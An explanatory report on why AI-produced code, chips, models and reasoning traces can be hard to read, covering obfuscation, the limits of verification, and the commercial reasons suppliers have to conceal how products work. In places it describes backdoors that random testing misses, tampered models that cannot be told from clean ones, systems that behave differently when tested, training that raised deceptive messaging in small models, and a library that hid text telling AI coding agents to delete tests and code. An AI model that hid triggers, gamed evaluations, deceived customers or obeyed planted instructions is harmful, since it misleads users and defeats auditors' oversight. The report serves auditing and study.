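# Deliberately illegible AI outputs: commercial incentives and the limits of verification

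## What illegible output is and what an auditor needs to recover

An AI output is illegible when a competent reader, human or AI, would need a great deal of effort to understand it from the output itself. This report concerns outputs that other people run or build: computer programs, chips and other engineering designs, and trained AI models. AI systems now help to produce all of these. A company that sells them has a commercial reason to keep them hard to read, since a rival who understands a product can copy it. But this also makes it hard for customers, regulators and auditors to find out what the product does.

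A small example shows what making code illegible involves. The Python function below takes a string of digits and checks whether the digits in even positions have the same sum as those in odd positions, counting from zero.

```python
def is_balanced(digits):
    even_total = 0
    odd_total = 0
    for position, digit in enumerate(digits):
        if position % 2 == 0:
            even_total += int(digit)
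        else:
            odd_total += int(digit)
    return even_total == odd_total
```

The next function does the same job.

```python
def q(a):
    s, f, i = 2, 0, 0
    while True:
        if s == 2:
            s = 0 if i < len(a) else 1
        elif s == 0:
            f += int(a[i]) * (1 - 2 * (i & 1))
            i += 1
            s = 2
        else:
            return f == 0
```

Both versions return True for "1221", and they return the same result as each other for any string of digits. The second version keeps one running total, adding the digits in even positions and subtracting the others, and the number `s` determines which step runs next. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) uses a version of this function to illustrate obfuscation, which means rewriting an artefact so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Two of the techniques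 in `q` are standard. Renaming removes the words that showed what each quantity was for, and control-flow flattening separates the steps and runs them all through one loop.

Le and colleagues report the results of an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of functions shorter than 15 lines. Renaming and flattening the code together lowered their accuracy modestly, from an already low 40% to 31%. The most experienced students did better when the names were misleading (56%, against 40% on the original code), but this may be noise because the 50 students were split into three groups.

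Illegibility is therefore a matter of how much effort reading takes, which depends on the reader. The measures that Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low proposed in 1997 and 1998, which *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) reviews, reflect this. Potency is how much a transformation of a program confuses a human reader. They calculated it by dividing the program's score on a complexity metric after the change by its score before. Resilience is how hard the transformation is to undo with an automatic tool, counting both the time a programmer needs to write the tool and the time and memory the tool needs to run. A transformation can have high potency but low resilience. The two measures are harder to separate for an auditing AI, meaning an AI system that inspects another system or its products, because it reads code somewhat as a person does and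 can also write and run the tools.

### Where illegibility comes from

Somebody scrambled `q` on purpose. Such deliberate concealment is the main worry with commercial AI output, but some artefacts are unreadable even though nobody tried to hide anything.

One innocent cause of illegible output is optimisation that doesn't reward legibility. At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi design radio chips with a search program that divides the layout into a three-dimensional grid of pixels. The program adds or removes metal at random, simulates the circuit after each change, and keeps the change only if performance improved. A layout gets no credit for making sense to an engineer. The finished layouts look like QR codes, but a commercial foundry has manufactured them and they work. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs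 Never Invented Before*, quotes Chenna as saying "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed such circuits by hand for nearly 30 years, has none either. Their method involves no machine learning, but a Princeton group that used deep learning had a similar result. Its lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, told The Engineer in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

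Complexity alone can have the same effect. An example is the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, it would run to more than 250,000 pages if written out for human readers, and even its author does not yet fully understand it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a human proof was also emerging within days. The length may therefore be due more to the first proof found than to the theorem, and an artefact that is too complex to read may have a readable equivalent that nobody has looked for.

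These innocent causes make deliberate concealment harder to detect. Hashemi can truthfully say that he does not know why a layout works. A supplier who had hidden an extra function in a layout could say the same, and an inspector who had only the layout would have little evidence to refute it. A supplier can also conceal without scrambling anything, by running the optimiser until it yields several designs that perform equally well and then shipping the one that outsiders find hardest to read.

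### Behaviour, mechanism and intent

An auditor of an illegible artefact may want to recover its behaviour (what it does on every input), its mechanism (how its parts produce that behaviour) or the intent behind it (what its maker wanted it to do). The Volkswagen emissions scandal illustrates the distinction well, because investigators had to establish each by different means.

Regulators tested diesel cars on rollers, following a published profile of speed over time, and measured the exhaust. Volkswagen's cars passed, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) explains the mechanism, which the team worked out by taking apart the software of the Bosch-built engine controller. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within limits so wide that ordinary driving easily met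 them. If they were, it set the engine to its clean, test-passing mode. It then checked for signs that no test was under way. In versions from 2007 onwards, one check compared distance travelled with time elapsed. The software stored up to seven pairs of distance-time curves, several of which closely bracketed a known official test, and it switched to the dirtier road settings once the car had strayed outside every pair. Bosch's documentation called the controlling signal the "customer-specific acoustic condition".

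Finding the mechanism in the first car let Contag and colleagues write a program to search for the same logic elsewhere. They ran it on 926 versions of the controller software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, a result that exhaust testing could not have produced.

Intent is harder to recover, because the same structure can serve different purposes. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which it wasn't during official tests. The company had been trying to fix a stalling problem, but the cars exceeded the carbon monoxide limit on the road, and it had to pay an $11 million fine and recall them. Described abstractly, the Cadillac and the Volkswagen have the same design. Each detects conditions that rule out an official test, then changes how the engine runs.

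The Fiat 500X is a less clear case still. Contag and colleagues found that its software cleaned the exhaust catalyst less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. A timer does not detect anything, and Fiat Chrysler had already declared in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for recognising a laboratory test. But the Bosch documentation for the car divides the logic into one branch for the "homologation cycle" (the official approval test) and another for "real driving". Those labels are much stronger evidence of purpose than the timer. Volkswagen's "acoustic" label, by contrast, was misleading, and a reader could correct it only by examining the code and the curves. Contag and colleagues got such documents from car-tuning websites and could not be absolutely certain that they were genuine, so they checked key elements against the software itself.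 Even after a mechanism is recovered, turning it into evidence takes work. A later talk, CCC's *10 years of Dieselgate*, dealt with the challenge of documenting such black boxes in expert reports that stand up in court.

Two people can write the same program for different reasons, so an auditor can only infer the maker's intent. The evidence can come from only three sources: the artefact's behaviour, its structure, and the records of how it was made. For an AI-made artefact, those records would include the instructions the AI system received, earlier drafts, and its reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Obfuscation degrades the evidence from structure, and if the supplier also withholds the records, the auditor is left with only the artefact's behaviour.

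An auditor can know what a system does without knowing how it works, or the reverse. The designers of the radio chips can measure what the circuits do but cannot explain how they do it. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, illustrates the reverse with a program of about ten lines. A beginner could understand every line and still not know what the program will do. It checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and prints "Hello world!" if it finds one that is not. Whether it ever prints anything depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that no such number exists. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers need not be prime so long as each has an odd number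 of prime factors.

### Why testing cannot settle behaviour

Barak's program is one hard case, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can handle all such cases. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

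If a checker could always tell whether a program returns True on at least one input, we could use it to find out whether any program A finishes on a given input. We would write a new program that runs A on that input, discards the result, and returns True. The new program returns True exactly when A finishes, so checking it would settle the question. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist. The same argument works for any other semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

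Rice's theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes is easy to decide. Safety, however, depends on what a system does. The paper concludes that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a general AI system over all inputs. Rice's theorem does not establish this for any one particular system. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) correctly limits the theorem to ruling out a procedure that works for every program. Somebody may still be able to reach a verdict on a given program, as anybody can for `is_balanced`. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the impossibility to AI verifiers, provided that the verifier is well-behaved and that a program cannot acquire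 the property in question merely by calling the verifier.

An auditor may therefore succeed in checking an individual artefact, and can refuse any artefact whose form prevents checking. But Rice's theorem rules out a universal scanner that accepts whatever a supplier submits and always returns the right answer.

Many real artefacts are also finite in a way that puts them outside the theorem. If a program takes a fixed input of 256 bits, always stops, and remembers nothing between runs, a tester can in principle try every input and record the results. But there are 2^256 inputs, or about 10^77. A machine that made a billion billion runs per second would need about 10^59 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

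An auditor can instead test a sample of inputs to estimate how often an artefact misbehaves. If a million randomly chosen inputs all produce the right answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the artefact fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way. But suppose a supplier adds a line to `is_balanced` that makes it return True for one particular string of 77 digits. There are 10^77 such strings, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss that one. The added line would create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger.

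A person reading the plain version would spot the line in seconds. Reading lets an auditor cover all 10^77 cases with one argument about the structure, and illegibility is a problem mainly because it prevents this.

Volkswagen's cars defeated testing in a different way. They misbehaved routinely on the road, but the tests missed it because the manufacturer knew in advance which inputs the testers would use, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

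### Access and computing power

What an auditor can learn depends on the access the supplier gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only run the artefact and observe the results. With white-box access, the auditor has the full code, circuit or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Barak illustrates the difference with two examples. If a program prints its author's credit card number whenever the input is 0, an auditor with black-box access can find the number, and no obfuscation can hide it without changing what the program does. If the number is instead in a comment that has no effect on the program, only someone with the code can find it, and a good obfuscator should remove it. The most ambitious form of obfuscation aims to make white-box access no more useful than black-box access.

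Whether that is possible depends on how much computing the auditor can do. Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the problem size n, meaning no faster than some fixed power such as n² or n³. For n = 256, n³ is about 17 million steps, which a laptop can do in a moment, while trying all 2^n inputs is the hopeless task described above. The definition also includes some procedures that are useless in practice, such as one that takes n^100 steps.

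Artefacts from two suppliers are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient procedure can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing. In a test of this, a referee tosses a coin to choose a supplier and hands one of its artefacts to the auditor, who has to name the supplier. If the artefacts are indistinguishable, every efficient strategy is right barely more than half the time, and its advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the size of the artefacts, n, grows. The artefacts may still differ, and an auditor with unlimited time might name the supplier correctly every time.

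In the strongest results on concealment, no efficient test can detect the difference between two programs or models. After indistinguishability obfuscation, such a test can't tell which of two equally large, functionally identical programs was the original. Some backdoor constructions also make a tampered model computationally indistinguishable from a clean one. These guarantees generally rest on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution. A fast enough algorithm for that problem would remove the guarantee.

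## Why a company might want its AI's output to be hard to analyse

Obfuscating a product costs money, so a supplier has a reason to do it only if it prevents a larger loss. Suppose that a rival who can read the product has a probability p of bringing out a damaging copy, and that obfuscation lowers this probability to q. If a copy would cost the supplier an amount L in lost sales, concealment pays when

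(p − q) × L > O + M + T

Here O is the cost of obfuscating, M is the extra cost of maintaining something hard to read, and T is the business the supplier loses because customers trust the product less.

In an invented example, a supplier of delivery-planning software would lose $10 million if someone copied the software. Obfuscation would lower the chance of that from 30% to 10%, for an expected saving of 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. It would cost the supplier $1.5 million: $0.2 million for the obfuscation itself, $0.8 million for extra maintenance and $0.5 million in lost trust. The expected net gain would be $0.5 million.

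The maintenance cost depends on who maintains the code. A supplier can keep M small by keeping a readable original for its own engineers and shipping only the scrambled version. If customers have to maintain the code themselves, the supplier's T is larger because they pay less or buy elsewhere.

Obfuscation can also save money by only delaying a copy. If a copy would cost the same supplier $500,000 a month, a four-month delay again saves $2 million. A delay may be enough if the supplier will replace the product within the year anyway.

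### How cheap copying changes the sum

AI can make copying cheaper in several ways, some of which strengthen the incentive to make output hard to analyse while others weaken it. The table uses the $10 million loss and $1.5 million cost from the example and changes only the two probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| What a rival's AI can do | p | q | Loss avoided | Net gain from concealing |
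|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful (the case above) | 0.3 | 0.1 | $2.0m | +$0.5m |
| Copy readable code cheaply, but struggle with obfuscated code | 0.9 | 0.3 | $6.0m | +$4.5m |
| Copy obfuscated code almost as cheaply | 0.9 | 0.8 | $1.0m | −$0.5m |
| Rebuild the product from its behaviour, without reading the code | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0 | −$1.5m |

The incentive is therefore strongest while AI reads plain code well and obfuscated code badly. It disappears if AI can understand obfuscated code, or doesn't need to.

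The best-known case of AI copying is close to the last row. In February 2026 an engineering manager at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used Anthropic's Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* puts the cost at about $1,100 in model fees over more than 800 sessions. Cloudflare had tried once before and failed. This time the AI wrote almost every line, and the result covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers. It was still experimental and could not yet build static pages in advance, but one customer was already running it on a live government website.

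Faulkner gives four reasons why it worked: Next.js had extensive documentation, it had thousands of public tests, a good build tool already existed to serve as a base, and the models had recently become able to handle a codebase of that size. The AI sometimes looked into the internals of Next.js to trace a bug, but mostly it wrote new code and ran tests, many of them taken from the original project, until they passed. Scrambling the source of Next.js would have slowed this work only a little, and hiding the tests would have slowed it more. The software blog jmmv.dev (2026) calls test suites "THE secret sauce to keep agents on track", and concludes that keeping them secret would hinder copies but also be difficult and annoying. Documentation is even harder to hide, because customers need it to use the product.

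Cheap rebuilding may also reduce L. If any competent rival can produce the same code in a week, the code was not worth much to begin with, and the supplier's advantage must come from something else, such as its reputation or its judgement about what to build next.

### What trade-secret law leaves unprotected

In the United States, the law generally doesn't stop a company from using what it learned by taking a rival's product apart. The two main trade secret statutes are the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which 48 states have adopted in some form, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* explains that both protect information that derives value from not being generally known or "readily ascertainable", as long as its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Both forbid acquiring it by "improper means" but expressly exclude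 reverse engineering from that phrase, so a company that lawfully buys a rival's product and works out its secret may use it.

This strengthens the incentive to conceal, because the technical difficulty of understanding a product on open sale provides much of the protection that a legal prohibition otherwise would. AI could weaken the legal position further. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that as AI tools get better at inferring how a product works, courts may treat more information as readily ascertainable, and therefore not a trade secret. The owner would then have no trade-secret claim even against a departing employee who took it. Obfuscation might help, since a supplier could argue that information it had scrambled was neither easy to ascertain nor carelessly guarded. However, the two law firms' articles don't report any court accepting that argument.

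How a rival gets the information still matters. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Secret Formula* (2025) describes Compulife v. Newman, in which the defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anybody could lawfully look up quotes, but the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that taking them on that scale was improper. In OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical, the plaintiff alleges that a competitor logged in to its medical AI with false credentials and used crafted prompts to extract the instructions that governed it. The court had not ruled on this by September 2025. If an AI's user had done nothing improper, Troutman Pepper Locke think a court might well find that the AI had lawfully reverse engineered the secret.

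Suppliers have other legal tools. They can ban reverse engineering in their terms of service, which binds customers but does little about a stranger who obtains the product elsewhere. They can also apply for patents. Fenwick's *When Code Writes Itself* argues that patents are becoming more important because trade secrets do not prevent reverse engineering or independent development. Unlike obfuscation, a patent requires the applicant to publish how the invention works, in return for the right to stop others using it. But patents take years to obtain, and much software does not qualify.

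### What software makers have done so far

A few open-source businesses concealed their work in 2025 and 2026, but none of these cases fully fits the theory that AI copying is driving companies to do so. If the theory were right, some of the first signs should come from businesses like them, because they publish their code and so have the most left to conceal.

Bear, a small blogging platform, is the clearest case of a response to copying. In September 2025 (*New Bear license*, 2025), its developer, Herman Martinus, withdrew the permissive licence that had let anybody reuse the code. In *Bear is now source-available*, he complained that people had set up competing services after "only a few hours of modification", and that AI now let them do it by typing one sentence. The new licence is a legal defence that only forbids others to offer Bear as a hosted service. The code remains public and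 fully legible, partly because Martinus had wanted users to be able to check Bear's privacy claims.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its production codebase in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives security as the only reason, arguing that AI can scan public code for weaknesses and that publishing it is like "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company released a separate version for hobbyists.

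The forum-software company Discourse (2026) responded by announcing that it would stay open. One of its founders argued that security was a convenient justification for a business decision, and that companies usually close their code because of competitive pressure, such as the fear that a well-funded rival will sell a hosted version at half the price. That is an outsider's guess about Cal.com, and the post offers no evidence for it. The post's technical argument is stronger. A web application sends much of its code to every user's browser, and AI can find weaknesses in compiled programs and running services without the source. Closing the repository therefore hides less from attackers than from volunteers who would have reported bugs. Discourse's own AI scans had led to 50 security fixes in its latest monthly release.

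A third apparent case turned out to be a pair of jokes. In February 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported in *tldraw issue* that the drawing library tldraw was moving its tests to a private repository, apparently in response to Cloudflare's project. Its maintainer had also proposed translating the source code into Traditional Chinese to keep AI agents from replicating it. The maintainer then explained that hiding the tests would complicate and slow development, and that the product's value came from good decisions about what to build, so in terms of the inequality, M was too high and L too low.

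Some projects keep their tests private. *Open Source in the age of AI* (2026), by the founder of the publishing platform Ghost, lists this among the defences that maintainers were already using before AI made copying so easy. The post also predicts that closed products with a public interface will soon be as easy to clone as Next.js was. If so, Cal.com's step would give it little protection from copying, whatever the reason for it.

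These companies were all deciding whether to publish code, and none of them delivered deliberately unreadable code to a customer. Apart from the reasoning traces that some AI companies withhold, there is little public evidence that suppliers make AI output hard to analyse for commercial reasons. No study appears to have measured deliberate illegibility in AI-written code.

Researchers have instead studied code that is hard to maintain by accident. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) examined projects whose developers describe what they want and accept the AI's code with little review. The developers regenerated parts of the program instead of working out what was wrong, and redundant files, unused modules and conflicting logic piled up. The code often could not be traced to the prompts and model versions that produced it, so an auditor would also have lacked records that might have shown its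 purpose. *Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) contrasts such code with old software that became unreadable over years of undocumented changes. Somebody once understood the old software, but AI-generated code may never have been legible to anyone. It is still unclear how much this matters in the long run. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) observes that existing studies mostly take static measurements of new code and do not follow it from release to release.

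If a supplier's AI writes tangled code by default, the supplier doesn't need to pay to obscure it. Making the code clear would cost money and might help a rival, so the supplier has two reasons to leave it tangled. An outsider could hardly tell whether the supplier had done so on purpose or through neglect.

### Concealment from customers

A supplier may also want to hide a product's workings from its customers. If only the supplier understands the code well enough to change it, customers have to return for every repair and extension, and moving to a competitor means starting again. Economists call this lock-in, and it brings the supplier future revenue from customers who would otherwise leave.

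The evidence for this motive is thin. Next.js is a possible example, although its source code is public. When a developer prepares a Next.js site for release, the framework turns it into a bundle of files in its own format. Faulkner complains that anyone who wants to run the site on Cloudflare or another competing host has to reshape those files first. The OpenNext project does this, but it has to reverse-engineer the format, which changes unpredictably between versions. Whatever the reason for the format, it makes switching hosts harder for customers. But the complaint comes from a competitor, and Faulkner also reports that the makers of Next.js were developing an official way to connect other hosts, with Cloudflare's help. Engineers can easily produce an awkward format by designing for their own systems first.

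Customers can defend themselves against lock-in better than against most forms of concealment, because they can ask to see the code before they buy. A supplier that refuses will lose some customers. This defence is weaker if customers have no engineers to judge the code, or if the code is readable at first and becomes harder to read with each update.

### Concealment from regulators: Volkswagen

A supplier that hides behaviour from a regulator saves the cost of complying, S, but risks a penalty, F, if it is caught. If the chance of detection is d, a supplier with no scruples has a financial incentive to hide the behaviour when S > d × F. Illegible output lowers d, which makes this condition easier to meet.

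The best-documented precedent is Volkswagen's engine software, which cut back the emissions controls when it detected that the car was not being tested. The motive was commercial. Contag and colleagues explain that a diesel engine can cut its nitrogen oxides by recirculating exhaust gas, but this produces more soot, which the car's particulate filter has to trap. According to a complaint they cite by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles under normal load, and the rules required 120,000. Other controls used extra fuel. Cutting back the controls on the road spared the filter and improved the car's performance.

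Volkswagen's emissions cheating was uncovered by measuring exhaust, not by reading the software. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, tested Volkswagen diesels in ordinary use and found far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory tests had shown. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its Californian counterpart demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification. By then it had been selling such cars for at least six years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the agency's formal notice to 18 September 2015.

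The inspectors had neither the code nor any explanation of it, so they could only treat the engine as a black box. Even Volkswagen's own engineers may not have had complete information about the software. Contag and colleagues found that Bosch wrote the software and its documentation, and that carmakers adjusted it for each model by setting numerical constants. Working out what a particular car would do therefore required both the code and the constants. A premium car may contain 100 million lines of software, so even an inspector who had all of it would have needed to know where to look.

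Volkswagen could hide its cheating without deliberately obfuscating the software, because ordinary compiled code is hard to read and nobody outside the two companies had a reason or an invitation to try. Regulators relied on heavy fines to deter cheating, but fines work poorly when the chance of detection is small.

In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) applies the idea of a defeat device to AI. By this definition, an AI system contains a defeat device if some feature of the input distinguishes a test from real use, the system's behaviour changes with that feature in an undisclosed way, and the change improves its test results. An AI model that openly refuses a suspicious request would not qualify, because its behaviour is disclosed.

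Ferrara's commercial example is Llama-4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version labelled "experimental" to LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two models, and it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and tightened the rules. The case fits the definition only loosely, since there were two models with no hidden switch inside either, and the label hinted at the difference. But the motive was much the same as Volkswagen's, and the case shows that reading code would not be enough, because an auditor also has to confirm that the product tested is the one the supplier sells.

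### Deception that nobody ordered

Somebody at Bosch wrote the Volkswagen code deliberately, but an AI system might learn to mislead without being told to, if its maker trains it on commercial success and customers don't notice the deception. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news events. Each message was based on a real product description, biography or article. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the simulated people had thought about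 both messages. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for claims that departed from these sources.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model that was only as persuasive as the original would win 50% of contests against it.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
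| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. El and Zou also found that training made sales pitches more persuasive to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases.

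The paper's abstract makes the gains appear to come with more deception than they did. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, deception rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% of messages to 2.41%. The abstract's election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes and 22.3% more disinformation, come from different models. Deception and success also did not always rise together. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales barely increased, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

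The experiment is only indirect evidence about illegible code, because it measured honesty and did not reward models for being hard to understand. It does make it more plausible that code could become illegible because training on what customers reward erodes a quality they fail to check. If a company trained a coding model only on whether its programs passed their tests and sold well, that training would not protect readability either. The experiment did not test whether readability would decline, or whether a model rewarded for resisting copying would learn to obfuscate.

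### What pushes towards legible output

The strongest pressure against concealment ought to come from customers who have to maintain what they buy. They need to find faults and change the program as their needs change, and they can switch suppliers if they can't do this. Hidden behaviour can quickly destroy trust, as happened with the testing library jqwik. Its maintainer made it print an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete tests and code, and used control codes to hide the text from people. A project that depended on jqwik dropped it, calling the episode "a pattern we can't square with our trust requirements" (quoted by a reader at OSnews). The maintainer wanted to discourage the use of AI agents and had nothing to sell, so the case shows only how some users react to hidden behaviour once they discover it.

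Many customers will not notice that AI-written code is hard to understand. Those who accept it without reading it put no pressure on the supplier until something breaks. The usual automatic measures may not help them. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that code can pass its tests and score well on structural measures, such as the number of separate paths through a program, and still be hard for a person to understand. It suggests measuring how long a repair takes after a fault and how much effort reviewers spend. These measures would better protect customers against a supplier who only wanted its code to look legible, because they record what happens when somebody tries to work with the code.

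Using AI to maintain software could weaken the pressure further. Faulkner argues that programmers divide software into layers largely because people can't hold a whole system in their heads, and that AI needs fewer layers. A customer whose AI handles all the repairs might not care whether people can read the code. But the customer's AI may be the same model that a rival would use to copy the software. The supplier then can't make the code hard for the rival's AI to analyse without also hampering the customer's, unless it sells the maintenance too, which brings back lock-in.

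Benchmarks can reward legible output before a product is sold. In October 2026 the AI coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades an AI's proposed changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the company's own comparison. Maintainers seldom merge code they can't follow, so a model that scrambled its work should do badly. But the benchmark doesn't require suppliers to show anything, and a good score only describes how a model behaved on the benchmark. A company could still instruct the same model to write differently in its products.

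The EU's AI Act imposes duties mostly on the makers of AI systems, and these duties concern the systems rather than the code they write. The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must prepare technical documentation covering its general logic, main design choices and testing, and must design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must document its training and evaluation for the EU's AI Office and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The duty to inform those companies expressly leaves room for trade secrets. An ordinary program such as `is_balanced` is not an AI system merely because an AI wrote it, so these duties would not apply to it.

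An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. But the requirement applies to the models' developers, so a software company that only uses one of those models to write a product, then scrambles the result before selling it, would not have to submit the product to such an audit.

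The AI Act goes furthest in Article 74, which lets a market surveillance authority demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has already found tests and documentation insufficient. An authority in the position of the Volkswagen inspectors could therefore obtain the code, but the article sets no standard for how readable it has to be.

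## How AI companies hide their models' reasoning

The reasoning trace that a model writes before its answer is the best-documented case of competition making AI output harder to read. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to models that write long traces, and they bill customers for this text without letting them read it.

### Why a trace is worth copying

A company can improve its own model cheaply by training it on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, describe the usual procedure. The copier sends the better model (the teacher) a long list of questions and records its responses. It then trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce each response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training minimises

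loss = −Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the response)

The sum runs over every token of every recorded response, and P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is low when the student gives the teacher's text high probability. Computing it does not require access to the teacher's weights.

Developers have a commercial incentive to hide their models' reasoning traces, because rivals can train their own models on them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, calls a model's reasoning "a far denser training signal than its final answer". For example, if a rival records only the answer to 47 × 36, which is 1692, its model has just a token or two to learn from and can learn them by memorising the number. If the rival also records the trace "47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282, 1410 + 282 = 1692",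 its model has more tokens to learn from and can imitate a method that also works for other numbers.

### What customers receive instead

A customer who sends a question to one of these models gets an answer, a block of encrypted text containing the model's full reasoning, and possibly a readable summary of that reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide says "we don't expose the raw reasoning tokens", but customers can ask for the summary. The customer's software sends the encrypted block back with its next request, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task and the company may not have stored it.

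In one example, Panfilov and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The model answered in one line that the number is 1627 × 5003, so the divisor is 5003. The encrypted block that came with this answer was 36,180 characters long. Across their tests, the summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning.

The companies have given both commercial and non-commercial reasons for hiding traces. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it named "competitive advantage" as one factor, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI argued that a trace can reveal bad intentions only if the model writes freely, so the company should not train the model to make its trace polite or compliant. But it also did not want to show customers the unpolished traces. Anthropic's documentation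 for its Claude 4 models said that summaries kept the benefits of long reasoning "while preventing misuse", which could cover both distillation and dangerous content.

The worry about dangerous content has some basis. Panfilov and colleagues found hazardous information in the reasoning traces of models that had safely refused a malicious request in their visible answers. Hiding traces can therefore protect the public as well as the company, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

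### Rewriting a trace so that it teaches less

A developer could instead show customers a trace that is useful to read but bad to train on. Ma and colleagues tested this by having a second model rewrite each trace before the customer saw it. A student model trained on the rewritten traces had to be much less accurate than one trained on the originals, while the teacher model's own answers had to stay about as accurate as before. The text also had to stay coherent, so that a copier could not easily spot the change and remove it.

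In the simplest version, Ma and colleagues told the rewriting model in plain words what they wanted. In a stronger version, another model proposed many instructions. The researchers scored each instruction by training small student models on the resulting traces as a test and measuring how far the students' accuracy fell, and the model used those scores to propose better instructions. The researchers also tried calculating which changes to the text would make it hardest to learn from, but this worked less well.

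The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and the students were three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Rewriting the traces with the best instructions cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the originals, leaving it below 20% on both sets. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and about 22% on MATH.

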